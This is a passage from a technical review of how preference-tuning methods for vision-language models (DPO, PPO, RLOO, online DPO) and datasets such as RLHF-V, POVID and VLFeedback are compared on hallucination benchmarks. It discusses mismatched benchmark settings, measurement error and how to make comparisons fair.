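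The last row is harder to explain because Sarker and colleagues label it as a re-run of the 7B model, but three of its values (46.3, 22.6 and 52.1) are the same as those in the RLHF-V paper, where an appendix gives the model's size as 13 billion parameters. One match could be chance, since 52.1% is 50 answers out of 96 and many models score near that. Three matches are less likely to be chance, especially as people judged the hallucinations in one case and GPT-4 apparently did in the other. Two other papers also put the 7B model at about 54.6% on Object HalBench. Identical values do not prove copying, and confirming it would require the evaluation logs. Without them, the gains that Sarker and colleagues report over LLaVA-1.5 on these two benchmarks are less certain than their comparisons on LLaVA-1.6.

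Their row for RLHF-V raises a similar question. They say the literature results come from the original publications, and the Object HalBench figures do match. But the row also has AMBER scores and an MMHal-Bench mean of 2.5, neither of which the RLHF-V paper reports, so these must come from somewhere else. The MMHal-Bench hallucination rate is 51.0% in their table and 52.1% in the original, a difference of one answer (49 and 50 out of 96). These are probably different measurements that happen to be close, because people produced the original figure and the new one sits beside a mean rating of the kind that GPT-4 gives.

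### One benchmark name, several measurements

The table above also has two sets of Object HalBench scores for LLaVA-1.5-13B. Compared with the RLHF-V paper, Qiu and colleagues report a hallucination rate 10 points higher for responses and nearly 7 points lower for mentions, so no single correction could convert one pair of scores into the other. In the RLHF-V paper, Yu and colleagues used 300 COCO images and replaced CHAIR's word matching with ChatGPT, which they found better at identifying the objects in a description. They also excluded responses that mention no COCO object from the denominator. Qiu and colleagues followed the settings of a paper on the mDPO method.

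Scores reported on MMHal-Bench can measure different things. Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4 could not reliably detect hallucinations from the benchmark's incomplete text annotations, so they asked people to judge whether each answer contained one and used GPT-4 only to score informativeness. Their 52.1 for RLHF-V is therefore the percentage of answers that people judged to contain a hallucination, where lower is better, and not a mean score on the scale from 0 to 6. Amirloo and colleagues print this figure in brackets with a downward arrow and a note. Even two hallucination rates may not be comparable. Sun and colleagues, using GPT-4 as judge, report a rate of 57% for the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-RLHF, while the RLHF-V paper reports 65.6%.

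Qiu and colleagues average POPE F1 over the three kinds of question, while Sarker and colleagues report scores for only the adversarial questions, which are the hardest. A paper that copied both into one "POPE" column would put Sarker and colleagues at a disadvantage.

Changing the judge can reverse a result. Amirloo and colleagues graded the same models on MMHal-Bench with its original judge and with GPT-4o, the judge in their MMHalBench-V, using the same questions and grading prompt. One version of BDHS, which generates its rejected answers during training, scored lower than the untuned model with the original judge (2.80 versus 2.95) but higher with GPT-4o (2.99 versus 2.75).

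Researchers who want to add a row to an old table of scores assigned by GPT-4 should check that the exact version used is still available, because GPT-4 runs on OpenAI's servers and the company can retire or replace a version. If it isn't available, they need to grade both the old and new models with a current judge, which means downloading the old checkpoints or finding their saved answers.

Length is another hidden setting. A longer description has more chances to include an absent object, so a stricter limit on new tokens will tend to lower the share of descriptions with an error. Training can have the same effect. In the reference block of Qiu and colleagues, HA-DPO lowers the share of LLaVA-1.5's AMBER responses with a hallucination from 36.4% to 19.7%, but most of this apparent improvement may come from saying less. The share of annotated objects that the model mentions also falls,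 from 51.0% to 33.6%, while the hallucinated share of the objects it mentions falls only from 7.8% to 7.2%.

For this reason, Amirloo and colleagues object to reporting CHAIR scores without recall, the share of an image's objects that a description names. They also found the original CHAIR and Object HalBench noisy, and they report recall instead in their tables.

### Estimating the measurement error

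Even when one group runs everything itself, the same model can get two different scores. Amirloo and colleagues report two LLaVA-Bench scores for untuned LLaVA-1.6-7B, and the lower one, 78.96, comes from their comparison of online and offline DPO. (In online DPO, the model generates new answers during training, and a judge turns them into pairs.) They also report two scores for the model they tuned on POVID with ordinary DPO. How much tuning appears to help depends on which of these scores are compared.

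| Tuned model | Change from 80.85 | Change from 78.96 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on POVID, 78.63 | −2.22 | −0.33 |
| DPO on POVID, 78.05 | −2.80 | −0.91 |
| Online DPO on RLHF-V, 79.66 | −1.19 | +0.70 |

Depending on the row and column, DPO on POVID either lowers the score by almost 3 points or barely changes it, and online DPO on the RLHF-V data goes from a loss to a gain. The untuned model scores 2.95 or 3.06 on MMHal-Bench, so DPO on POVID, at 3.16, improves on it by 0.21 or 0.10. Amirloo and colleagues do not explain why the scores differ. Whatever the cause, a change of one or two points on LLaVA-Bench is too small to interpret from a single run.

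A second kind of error comes from the choice of questions. If the 96 questions in MMHal-Bench are an independent random sample of the questions one might ask, a hallucination rate $p$ measured on $n$ questions has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $n = 96$, the standard error is 5.1 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 10 points either way. AMBER is much larger, with 1,004 samples according to *Attention Reallocation*. If all of them were descriptions, a rate of 36.4% would have a standard error of 1.5 points.

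The mean rating needs one more assumption, because papers rarely report how widely the ratings vary. Suppose that half of the answers get a 1 and half get a 5. The standard deviation $s$ is then 2, and the standard error of the mean is $2/\sqrt{96} = 0.20$. Two models that answer the same questions tend to find the same ones difficult, which makes their difference more precise. If $r$ is the correlation between their ratings, the standard error of the difference is

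$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}} = s\sqrt{\frac{2(1-r)}{n}}$$

With $r = 0.5$ this is again 0.20, and a gain must exceed about 0.40 to be distinguishable from chance at the usual 95% level. With $r = 0.8$ the threshold is about 0.25. Silkie's gain (0.13) is below both thresholds, while POVID's (0.27) exceeds only the lower one. Authors who save the rating for each question can calculate $s$ and $r$ instead of guessing them.

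These formulas account only for the choice of questions, not for variation between repeated runs on the same questions, such as the shift from 2.95 to 3.06, or for mistakes by the judge. Amirloo and colleagues checked the judge by hand when comparing two models on MMHal-Bench and disagreed with it in 21 of 96 cases. The judge had marked some valid answers as hallucinated, passed some hallucinations as correct, and often underrated how helpful an answer was. Sun and colleagues had found 94% agreement with people, but only on whether an answer contained a hallucination, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

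POPE doesn't use a judge, but it inherits errors from the COCO labels. For example, one label says that an image contains no car, but it is disputed whether the vehicle in it is a car or a truck. Amirloo and colleagues found about 20 doubtful labels among 100 errors. They looked only at questions the model had got wrong, so that rate can't be assumed to hold for all POPE labels. For a model with 87% accuracy, a fifth of the errors is 2.6 percentage points, so correcting those labels could raise its score to at most 89.6%. Some answers marked correct may also depend on bad labels, which would lower that figure. For comparison, POVID's reported gain on POPE was 1 point.

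### When copying is reasonable

Copying a published score saves money, and it is sometimes the only option because the weights or data are not public. It also preserves the original tuning, whereas a competitor may re-train the method with unsuitable settings. The published score for CHiP describes the version that Fu and colleagues released, with the dataset size and loss weights they selected. That version is the relevant one for someone deciding which existing model to download.

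The compute needed for retraining is a weaker reason to copy a baseline's results when the baseline is a small model trained with DPO. Fu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.6-7B with CHiP in about three hours on four H100s, and Yu and colleagues trained RLHF-V in under an hour on eight A100s. Repeating a human evaluation takes more effort, because someone has to judge every model's answers again.

Fu and colleagues sensibly compare CHiP mainly with standard DPO on the same two base models. They also list other VLMs for reference, but state that these "cannot be directly compared" because their base models, preference data and methods differ. Authors who want more from a copied score can do an easy check first. They can evaluate the competitor's untuned base model with their own setup and compare the result with the base score in the competitor's paper. If the two scores are close, the evaluations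 are probably similar, and the copied score is usable as a rough guide. If they differ by as much as 0.56 on MMHal-Bench, the gap between the POVID and RLAIF-V papers' scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B, the authors should re-evaluate the competitor's checkpoint or leave the row out.

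## Comparing preference datasets on one base model at equal size

To find out which preference dataset works best, researchers have to train the same base model on each with the same algorithm. Amirloo and colleagues at Apple did this in July 2024 with LLaVA-1.6-7B and DPO. They used three datasets. In VLFeedback, GPT-4V ranked the answers. The other two, RLHF-V and POVID, pair an answer with an edited version of it. People corrected flawed answers for RLHF-V, and GPT-4V added errors to good ones for POVID.

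### Three datasets, whole and cut to 5,000 pairs

The team trained first on each full dataset, then on a random sample of 5,000 examples from each. Sampling removed about 94% of VLFeedback and 71% of POVID, but only 12% of RLHF-V. Recall is the percentage of an image's labelled objects that the model mentions.

| Training data | POPE | MMHal-Bench | MMHalBench-V | LLaVA-Bench | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
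| None | 86.40 | 2.95 | 2.75 | 80.85 | 68.13 |
| VLFeedback, 80k | 81.84 | 2.96 | 2.99 | 90.55 | 66.67 |
| VLFeedback, 5k | 86.31 | 2.92 | 3.00 | 83.10 | 68.03 |
| POVID, 17k | 88.09 | 3.16 | 3.07 | 78.05 | 73.48 |
| POVID, 5k | 88.18 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 81.89 | 71.80 |
| RLHF-V, 5.7k | 83.86 | 3.15 | 3.26 | 70.58 | 64.26 |
| RLHF-V, 5k | 84.39 | 3.25 | 3.35 | 72.09 | 64.68 |

On MMHal-Bench, POVID scores highest at full size with 3.16, followed by RLHF-V with 3.15 and VLFeedback with 2.96. At equal size, RLHF-V leads with 3.25, while POVID (2.93) and VLFeedback (2.92) are level with the untuned model. POVID's full-size lead of 0.01 is meaningless on a test with 96 questions, so RLHF-V's move into first place is a smaller change than it seems. On MMHalBench-V, where the judge is given the image, RLHF-V leads at both sizes.

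The two RLHF-V rows also show roughly how noisy the scores are. Their training sets are nearly the same, yet their scores differ by 0.10 on MMHal-Bench, 0.5 on POPE and 1.5 on LLaVA-Bench. Gaps of that size between two datasets are not worth interpreting.

The changes on LLaVA-Bench are much larger. VLFeedback's score falls from 90.55 to 83.10 when the dataset is cut to equal size, and its lead over POVID shrinks from 12.5 points to 1.2. Most of its advantage on this test therefore came from having more data, or from the longer training that goes with it. POVID's score rises from slightly below the untuned model's to slightly above it.

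Tuning on RLHF-V lowers the LLaVA-Bench score from 80.85 to about 71 at either size, so dataset size can't explain the drop. Recall also falls by about four points, which suggests that the tuned model's answers cover less of each image. LLaVA-Bench gives higher scores to complete answers, so a model that leaves out doubtful details would do badly on it but well on a hallucination test. The best dataset therefore depends on whether a developer cares more about complete answers or about avoiding hallucinations.

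Amirloo and colleagues also point out that a smaller dataset can change the model less, so the scores stay closer to where they started. VLFeedback shows this most clearly. Training on the full dataset lowers the POPE score by 4.6 points and the scores on TextVQA and GQA, two tests of short answers, by nearly 2 points each. With 5,000 pairs, all three scores are within about 0.2 points of the untuned model's.

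### The earlier comparison on LLaVA-1.5

Five months earlier, Zhou and colleagues had compared datasets on LLaVA-1.5-7B in the POVID paper, without equalising the sizes. Their main row for POVID also includes its second training stage, which the other datasets did not get, so the first-stage result from their ablation is the fairer one to compare. Their "Human-Preference" row evidently uses LLaVA-RLHF's set of comparisons.

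| Training data | Type of pair | Size | CHAIRs (lower is better) | POPE | MMHal-Bench | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 66.8 | 85.90 | 2.42 | 63.4 |
| VLFeedback | Ranked by GPT-4V | 80k | 56.3 | 83.72 | 2.62 | 62.1 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | Ranked by people | 10k | 54.0 | 81.50 | 2.53 | 63.7 |
| RLHF-V | Edited by people | 1.4k or 5.7k, depending on the release | 44.6 | 86.20 | 2.59 | 65.4 |
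| POVID, first stage | Edited by GPT-4V | 17k | 39.6 | 86.04 | 2.65 | 67.5 |
| POVID, both stages | As above, plus noisy images | 17k | 31.8 | 86.90 | 2.69 | 68.7 |

Without the second stage, POVID's lead over RLHF-V on CHAIRs shrinks from 12.8 points to 5.0, and POVID falls slightly behind on POPE. It still leads on MMHal-Bench, but only by 0.03 over VLFeedback. The results from the text pairs alone therefore support a weaker claim than the paper's main table does.

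The two studies agree that POVID does best on POPE and MMHal-Bench at full size, although the earlier result on POPE depends on the second stage. They disagree about LLaVA-Bench. RLHF-V raises the score by 2 points on LLaVA-1.5 and lowers it by 10 on LLaVA-1.6, while VLFeedback lowers it by about 1 point on LLaVA-1.5 and raises it by nearly 10 on LLaVA-1.6. MM-Vet scores also change in opposite directions in the two papers. The difference in base model is the obvious possible explanation, but the training settings also differed, and the releases of RLHF-V may have too.

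### Changing one part of the pair at a time

A preference dataset consists of prompts, chosen answers and rejected answers, so even a size-matched comparison can't show which of these made the difference. To separate their effects, Amirloo and colleagues built variants of VLFeedback and trained LLaVA-1.6-7B on 5,000 pairs from each. VLFeedback suited this purpose because its prompts come from nine datasets and each has four answers, which allows many variants.

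| Prompts | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | POPE | MMHal-Bench | MMHalBench-V | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine datasets | Any model | Lower-ranked answer | 86.31 | 2.92 | 3.00 | 83.10 |
| Nine datasets | Any model | Chosen answer with errors | 85.59 | 3.39 | 3.33 | 86.65 |
| LLaVA's SFT data | Any model | Chosen answer with errors | 87.63 | 2.85 | 2.96 | 86.55 |
| LLaVA's SFT data | GPT-4V | Chosen answer with errors | 86.78 | 3.30 | 3.02 | 86.77 |
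| LLaVA's SFT data | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Chosen answer with errors | 87.52 | 3.03 | 3.01 | 88.64 |

The researchers first changed the rejected answer. Two ranked answers usually come from different models and differ in style and length as well as accuracy. To remove the differences in style and length, they had GPT-4 rewrite the chosen answer with a believable error, such as the wrong title for a book in the picture. This raised both MMHal scores and the LLaVA-Bench score but lowered the MM-Vet score by 5 points.

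The error has to be impossible to spot without the image. When the researchers used a weaker model to write the errors, or added a sentence saying the answer was wrong, the tuned model did worse. Presumably it could then learn to reject the bad answers from their wording alone.

The team then replaced the varied prompts with ones from LLaVA's own SFT data, which the base model had already seen, and concluded that new prompts bring no substantial benefit. This conclusion is fair for LLaVA-Bench, where the score barely changed, and for POPE, where it rose by 2 points. It is harder to accept for hallucination in open answers, because the MMHalBench-V score fell by 0.37, more than it had gained from the change of rejected answers. The team suggests that longer answers may explain the fall, and recall did rise.

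The last change was to the source of the chosen answers. Answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, a weaker model than the one being tuned, worked about as well as answers from the stronger GPT-4V. The tuned model scored 88.64 on LLaVA-Bench with LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers and 86.77 with GPT-4V's. The two sources were level on MMHalBench-V, and GPT-4V's answers gave a score 0.27 higher on the original MMHal-Bench.

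This result still relied on strong models. GPT-4V had ranked each of the chosen LLaVA answers best among the answers to its prompt, and GPT-4 wrote the errors. Amirloo and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on the ranking, and suggest that a cheaper signal, such as users' thumbs up or down, might replace it. The prompts probably changed too, because the questions on which LLaVA-1.5-7B gives the best answer are unlikely to be the ones on which GPT-4V does.

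Even so, the kind of pair could make up for much of the difference in dataset size. Training on the 5,000 edited pairs in the last row gives a LLaVA-Bench score within 2 points of training on the full VLFeedback dataset, with a sixteenth of the examples and without the full dataset's loss on POPE. In their main results, Amirloo and colleagues call this variant "VLFeedbackCorrupted", which readers could easily mistake for the second row of the table.

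### Rejected answers from the model itself

The same paper also tests its own method, BDHS, in which the model being tuned writes the rejected answers. The method cuts each sentence of the chosen answer at a random point and has the model finish it with all but about 1% of the image's tokens masked. In one example, the model described a blue and red jetliner as white. Each new sentence starts from the original text, so an error in one sentence does not carry over into the rest of the answer. For sentences that begin with "yes" or "no", the method swaps the word half the time, because otherwise the first word would often reveal how the sentence should end. A separate language model then compares the result with the original. If they mean nearly the same thing, BDHS tries again, up to a total of five attempts.

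The team tested BDHS on the 5,000 POVID examples, replacing only GPT-4V's errors and keeping the images, prompts and chosen answers. LLaVA-Bench rose from 81.89 to 86.33 and recall from 71.80 to 75.58, but MMHalBench-V fell from 2.93 to 2.71. Generating the rejected answers during training rather than beforehand raised MMHalBench-V to 2.99. When the team replaced GPT-4's errors with BDHS on the VLFeedback examples, recall again rose and both MMHal scores again fell. The method seems to produce fuller descriptions without clearly reducing hallucination.

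These results deserve more caution than the comparison of published datasets, in which the Apple team had no entry of its own. The team tried several masking levels for BDHS and a version with noisy images, and scored them on the benchmarks it used for its main results. The POVID team had no chance to adjust the errors in its data to LLaVA-1.6 in the same way.

### A shared protocol with unequal sizes

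Wang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Oriented Preference Alignment for Enhancing Multi-Modal Comprehension Capability of MLLMs*, compared more recent datasets by training LLaVA-1.5-7B on each one with DPO for one epoch (a single pass through the data), under the same protocol. Their own dataset, IPA, has 89,000 pairs. A VLM checked sampled answers against a reference answer and the instruction, and each pair contains one answer that passed and one that failed. In the table, HallusionBench tests for visual illusions and for answers driven by language habits, and MMMU and MMStar test general understanding. Topic-Overwrite was made by rewriting the faulty parts of answers topic by topic.

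| Training data | POPE | HallusionBench | MM-Vet | MMStar | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8 | 25.9 | 29.2 | 32.4 | 36.3 |
| RLHF-V | 84.6 | 25.9 | 29.6 | 32.6 | 36.7 |
| RLAIF-V | 85.4 | 24.6 | 28.7 | 32.9 | 36.8 |
| VLFeedback | 74.8 | 32.0 | 32.8 | 33.5 | 36.8 |
| Topic-Overwrite | 84.5 | 25.8 | 31.3 | 32.8 | 36.7 |
| IPA, filtered | 85.7 | 26.7 | 34.1 | 33.3 | 37.4 |

IPA comes first on three of the five tests and VLFeedback on the other two. Nothing in the paper indicates that the dataset sizes were equalised, and with one epoch of training, a larger dataset also means more updates to the weights. At the batch size of 64 that Wang and colleagues used, 5,700 pairs from RLHF-V would give about 90 updates, while 80,000 from VLFeedback would give 1,250. RLHF-V's scores barely differ from the untuned model's, and it is unclear whether this is because the data was of little use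 or because the training was too short.

IPA also had an advantage over the other datasets because it was filtered to suit the base model. The full version made LLaVA-1.5-7B worse, so Wang and colleagues removed every example with an answer longer than 150 words. They suspected that the model's image encoder, with a resolution of 336 × 336, could not capture the details that long answers describe. If they were right, the same filter might have helped VLFeedback.

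They ran a similar comparison on a newer model, Qwen2-VL-7B, adding MMPR, a collection of three million pairs aimed mainly at reasoning. IPA led on eight of nine benchmarks, and MMPR led on the ninth, MMHal-Bench, with 3.9 to IPA's 3.7. IPA's answers came largely from Qwen2-VL-7B, which may have given IPA an advantage.

Training on the full VLFeedback dataset lowered POPE in every experiment, by 2.2 points in Zhou and colleagues', 4.6 in Amirloo and colleagues', and 10.0 and 1.5 in the two by Wang and colleagues. With 5,000 pairs, the loss on LLaVA-1.6 was 0.1 points. The harm therefore seems to come from training on a lot of this data. Its extent varies with the training settings, since the losses of 2.2 and 10.0 points both occurred on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

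*Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (2026) uses one mixture of 8,000 examples, drawn from RLAIF-V and TextVQA, to compare a new loss with three existing ones. Because the data is the same throughout, the results are little help in choosing between datasets.

### Human and AI feedback at the same size

Claims that AI feedback beats human feedback are often based on comparisons between unmatched models. *FGAIF* (2024), for example, reports that a VLM tuned on fine-grained AI feedback outscored LLaVA-RLHF-7B, and cites this as evidence that AI feedback is better. But LLaVA-RLHF's annotators compared whole answers, so the two models' feedback differed in level of detail as well as source.

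Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *VLFeedback*, a later paper on the dataset behind Silkie, matched the number of pairs. They tuned Qwen-VL-Chat on the 1,400 human corrections in RLHF-V and, separately, on 1,400 AI-rated pairs from VLFeedback, each made of the highest- and lowest-ranked answers to a prompt. The AI-rated pairs raised the scores on MM-Vet and on the perception part of MME, a broad test of perception and reasoning, while MMHal-Bench stayed about the same. The human corrections improved MMHal-Bench but lowered MM-Vet and MME's reasoning score. Li, Xie and colleagues conclude that AI feedback is more effective for all-round improvement.

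The Apple team's equal-size runs on LLaVA-1.6 show a similar split, with RLHF-V ahead on hallucination and behind on helpfulness. Two groups using different base models therefore found similar effects from RLHF-V's data. But neither comparison isolates the effect of human judgement, because RLHF-V also has different prompts, answers from fewer models, and edited rather than ranked pairs.

Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that the type of pair may matter more than whether a human or an AI judged it. On CHAIRs, the two ranked datasets score 56.3 and 54.0, and the two edited ones score 44.6 and 39.6. Each group has one human and one AI dataset. The datasets split the same way on POPE and LLaVA-Bench. The ranked datasets did not have too little data, since they include VLFeedback, the largest of the four. But the pattern does not hold on LLaVA-1.6, where at equal size VLFeedback falls between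 the two edited datasets on POPE and beats both on LLaVA-Bench.

A cleaner test would have people and an AI model judge the same pairs of answers, then train a separate model on each set of labels. Li and colleagues did part of this by having annotators re-judge 200 VLFeedback comparisons. GPT-4V agreed with the annotators 76% of the time, as often as the annotators agreed with one another. If that holds for the whole dataset, replacing GPT-4V's labels with human ones might not change the tuned model much.

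### What should be equal

Matching the number of pairs is the simplest choice, but a "pair" is not a standard amount of information. Let $\delta_t(y)$ be the log of the ratio between the tuned and reference models' probabilities for token $t$ of answer $y$, given everything before it. The log-ratio $\rho(y)$ in the DPO loss is the sum of these terms. If two answers are identical up to token $k$, where they first differ, the earlier terms cancel:

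$$\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l) = \sum_{t \ge k} \delta_t(y_w) - \sum_{t \ge k} \delta_t(y_l)$$

If the two answers are "The cap is yellow" and "The cap is red", only the colours contribute to the training signal, because the shared opening words cancel. Words shared after the first difference do not cancel exactly, because the text before them differs, but their contributions may still be similar. An edited pair therefore concentrates the training signal on a few words, while a ranked pair can spread it over two entirely different answers. Matching datasets by total tokens would equalise the compute needed to process the text, but it would also count the shared opening words, which add nothing to the training signal.

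Matching the datasets by annotation cost instead of size would give AI feedback far more data. Li and colleagues put the price of GPT-4V's ratings at $0.004 per prompt, which covers four answers and three criteria, and list LLaVA-RLHF's human comparisons at $0.50 each. At those prices, the $20 that pays for 5,000 AI-rated prompts would buy 40 human comparisons. They also say that AI feedback costs about 1/45 as much as human feedback, which would raise the number of human comparisons to 111. A comparison at equal cost would be the relevant one for a team with a fixed budget and no dataset yet.

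The full-size comparison is more useful for someone choosing among existing datasets, who has no reason to discard most of VLFeedback. Equal size is better for deciding what kind of pair to collect next, but the result of an equal-size comparison may still depend on which size the researchers pick. When Li and colleagues trained on different fractions of VLFeedback, performance hardly changed below 20% of the data, or about 16,000 prompts. Between 20% and 100%, MM-Vet rose from 45.1 to 49.9. This suggests that a test at 5,000 pairs would miss most of VLFeedback's benefit. Li and colleagues also found an improvement with only 1,400 pairs, which doesn't fit this pattern well, but those pairs had the widest gaps in ranking and may have taught the model more per pair.

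Training on several sizes of each dataset would avoid having to choose a single size for the comparison. Amirloo and colleagues did this in part, scoring seven checkpoints between 100 and 5,000 examples. In that range, their edited VLFeedback pairs did best on LLaVA-Bench and POVID had the highest recall, but 5,000 examples is well below the size at which Li and colleagues saw VLFeedback begin to help.

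## Comparing reinforcement learning with DPO on one base model

The comparisons above kept DPO fixed and changed the data. To compare algorithms, researchers have to keep the base model and data fixed and change the training method. This is hard with reinforcement learning because it learns from a reward model's scores instead of directly from preference pairs.

### What has to be equal

Online DPO shares features with both offline DPO and reinforcement learning. RLOO and GRPO, in the last row, are simpler relatives of PPO.

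| Method | Source of the answers | Source of the preference signal | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | A stored dataset | The dataset's labels | DPO |
| Online DPO | The VLM, during training | A judge model | DPO |
| PPO, RLOO, GRPO | The VLM, during training | A reward model or other scorer | Reward with a KL penalty |

Offline DPO and PPO differ in all three columns, so a gap between their results has at least three possible causes, which extra runs can separate. If offline DPO uses answers that the VLM wrote before training, labeled by the same judge as in online DPO, the two methods differ only in when the VLM wrote the answers. Online DPO and PPO with the same scorer differ only in the loss.

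Researchers can easily give both methods the same base model and prompts. To match the preference signal, they can train the reward model on the same pairs that DPO uses. The reward model must then judge new answers, which DPO never has to do. According to *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025), DPO has a different weakness because it may train on preferred answers that the model would hardly ever give, whereas PPO always trains on the model's own answers.

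Compute is harder to match, because reinforcement learning generates answers token by token during training, which is slow. *OViP* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter VLM with an online method that samples 16 answers per prompt. Training took about 17 hours on seven A800 processors, two of which generated images that ordinary reinforcement learning does not need. Two methods can therefore make the same number of passes through the prompts but use very different amounts of compute.

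### Reward models on unfamiliar pairs

Amirloo and colleagues trained reward models on POVID, RLHF-V and VLFeedback, then measured how often each one scored the chosen answer above the rejected one in held-out pairs from all three datasets. They ran the same test on two VLMs with no reward training, which they prompted to pick the better answer.

| Judge | Trained on | POVID pairs | RLHF-V pairs | VLFeedback pairs |
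|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model from LLaVA-1.6-7B | POVID | 99% | 34% | 59% |
| Reward model from LLaVA-1.6-7B | POVID and RLHF-V | 97% | 68% | 63% |
| Reward model from LLaVA-1.6-7B | VLFeedback | 76% | 53% | 82% |
| Reward model from LLaVA-1.5-7B | RLHF-V | 12% | 86% | 52% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B, asked directly | – | 93% | 82% | 79% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B, asked directly | – | 99% | 94% | 91% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the reward model trained on POVID did worse than chance on RLHF-V. The one trained on RLHF-V scored only 12% on POVID, so reversing all its choices would give 88%, slightly more than it scored on its own dataset. The way the pairs were made probably explains this. In POVID the original answer is chosen and the edited answer is rejected, while in RLHF-V it is the other way round. Amirloo and colleagues suspect that the reward models learned to tell original answers from edited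 ones, which would lead them to choose the wrong answer on the other dataset.

LLaVA-1.6-7B judged 82% of RLHF-V pairs correctly when prompted directly, but only 34% after reward training on POVID. The training seems to have replaced a fairly general ability with a shortcut that works on one dataset.

When the team used the POVID reward model for reinforcement learning, the VLM's answers collapsed under both PPO and RLOO. This was the team's closest attempt at a matched comparison, because DPO had trained on the same pairs from the same base model. DPO had improved results on both MMHal tests. It could have learned the shortcut too, but it never has to score new answers. In reinforcement learning, the reward model has to score answers written by the VLM, which are neither originals nor GPT-4V's edits, and those scores may mean very little. The failure shows that POVID's pairs are a poor basis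 for a reward model, but it doesn't show how PPO would do with a good one.

### PPO and RLOO against DPO

The reward model trained on VLFeedback allowed stable training. The team used it with PPO and with RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out), which needs no value model. For each prompt, RLOO samples $k$ answers and compares the reward $r_i$ of each with the average reward of the others:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

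Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more probable and the rest less probable. Suppose the VLM gives four answers about the hydrant's cap, one "yellow" with a reward of 1 and three "red" with a reward of 0. The correct answer gets $A = 1$ and each wrong one gets $-1/3$. Amirloo and colleagues also used four answers per prompt.

All the tuned models below use POVID's prompts except the one in the last row, which uses VLFeedback's.

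| Method | Preference signal | POPE | MMHal-Bench | MMHalBench-V | LLaVA-Bench | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86.40 | 2.95 | 2.75 | 80.85 | 68.13 |
| DPO | POVID pairs | 88.09 | 3.16 | 3.07 | 78.05 | 73.48 |
| PPO | VLFeedback reward model | 87.54 | 3.02 | 3.09 | 80.17 | 67.19 |
| RLOO | VLFeedback reward model | 87.17 | 2.94 | 2.72 | 78.72 | 64.57 |
| DPO | VLFeedback pairs | 81.84 | 2.96 | 2.99 | 90.55 | 66.67 |

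PPO beats DPO trained on POVID by 0.02 on MMHalBench-V, a gap far too small to interpret, and by 2.1 points on LLaVA-Bench. The LLaVA-Bench lead is also doubtful, because the same DPO setup scores 78.63 in other tables of the paper. The only large difference is DPO's 6-point lead in recall. PPO and RLOO used the same reward model and prompts but different training settings, and their MMHalBench-V scores differ by 0.37. Amirloo and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning did not reliably beat DPO, the simpler method.

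The comparison isn't fully matched, because the two methods used different preference data. DPO was trained on POVID's edited pairs, while PPO used a reward model trained on VLFeedback's rankings. The team also tried more settings for DPO than it reports trying for PPO.

Comparing PPO with the last row, which matches it in the source of the preferences but not in the prompts, gives a different result. PPO is 10 points behind on LLaVA-Bench and nearly 6 ahead on POPE. It would help to have the missing run, in which the VLFeedback reward model ranks answers to POVID's prompts and DPO trains on the resulting pairs.

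The team found it remarkable that the PPO and RLOO models resembled the DPO model trained on POVID, even though they had seen only POVID's prompts and images. They took this as a sign that the choice of prompts matters a great deal. For PPO, the resemblance may simply mean that training changed the model very little, since its scores on POPE and LLaVA-Bench are both within about a point of the untuned model's. Runs that reached a higher reward did no better on the benchmarks than runs with a stronger KL penalty.

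### Online and mixed DPO

For online DPO, Amirloo and colleagues had LLaVA-1.6-7B write pairs of answers to POVID's prompts, and a judge picked the better answer in each pair. They also tried mixed DPO, in which each example has an equal chance of using a stored pair or a new one.

| Method | Judge of the new answers | POPE | MMHal-Bench | MMHalBench-V | LLaVA-Bench | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
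| Offline DPO | – | 88.09 | 3.16 | 3.07 | 78.63 | 73.48 |
| Online DPO | LLaVA-1.6-34B | 86.49 | 2.88 | 2.94 | 82.61 | 68.45 |
| Online DPO | LLaVA-1.6-7B | 86.54 | 2.52 | 2.72 | 81.55 | 67.40 |
| Mixed DPO | LLaVA-1.6-34B | 88.03 | 2.83 | 3.10 | 82.75 | 74.53 |

Offline DPO does better on the hallucination tests, and online DPO does better on LLaVA-Bench. POVID's pairs target hallucination directly, whereas two answers from the same model may contain the same mistake. If both answers call a hydrant's yellow cap red, the judge can't use them to make a pair that teaches the correct color. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* raises the same objection to methods that take both answers from the model being tuned.

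Mixed DPO keeps the offline method's gains on POPE and recall and scores 4 points higher on LLaVA-Bench. But it leads by only 0.03 on MMHalBench-V and scores below the untuned model's 2.95 on the original MMHal-Bench, so Amirloo and colleagues overstate the results when they describe it as a consistent improvement over both other methods. On RLHF-V's prompts, where online DPO beat offline DPO on most tests, mixing the two brought no benefit.

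These runs do not isolate the effect of new answers, because the judge changed as well. The offline pairs use GPT-4V's edits, and the online pairs use a LLaVA model's verdicts. The quality of those verdicts seems to matter. With the 7B judge, the VLM was in effect grading itself, and it scored no better than the untuned model on MMHalBench-V. The 34B judge raised that score by 0.22 and the LLaVA-Bench score by about 1 point. Both differences are small for single runs, but they are consistent with the judges' accuracy on held-out pairs. The 34B model was also much more accurate than the VLFeedback reward model, so a comparison of online DPO with PPO in this paper would favour online DPO from the start.

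### IPO and SLiC

Three runs in the same study do share all their preference data. They compare DPO with two other offline losses, IPO and SLiC, on LLaVA-1.6-7B and the full POVID dataset. With $h = \beta\rho(y_w) - \beta\rho(y_l)$ for the gap that the DPO loss uses, the three losses for one pair can be written in a common form:

$$\text{DPO: } -\log\sigma(h) \qquad \text{IPO: } (h-1)^2 \qquad \text{SLiC: } \max(0,\,1-h)$$

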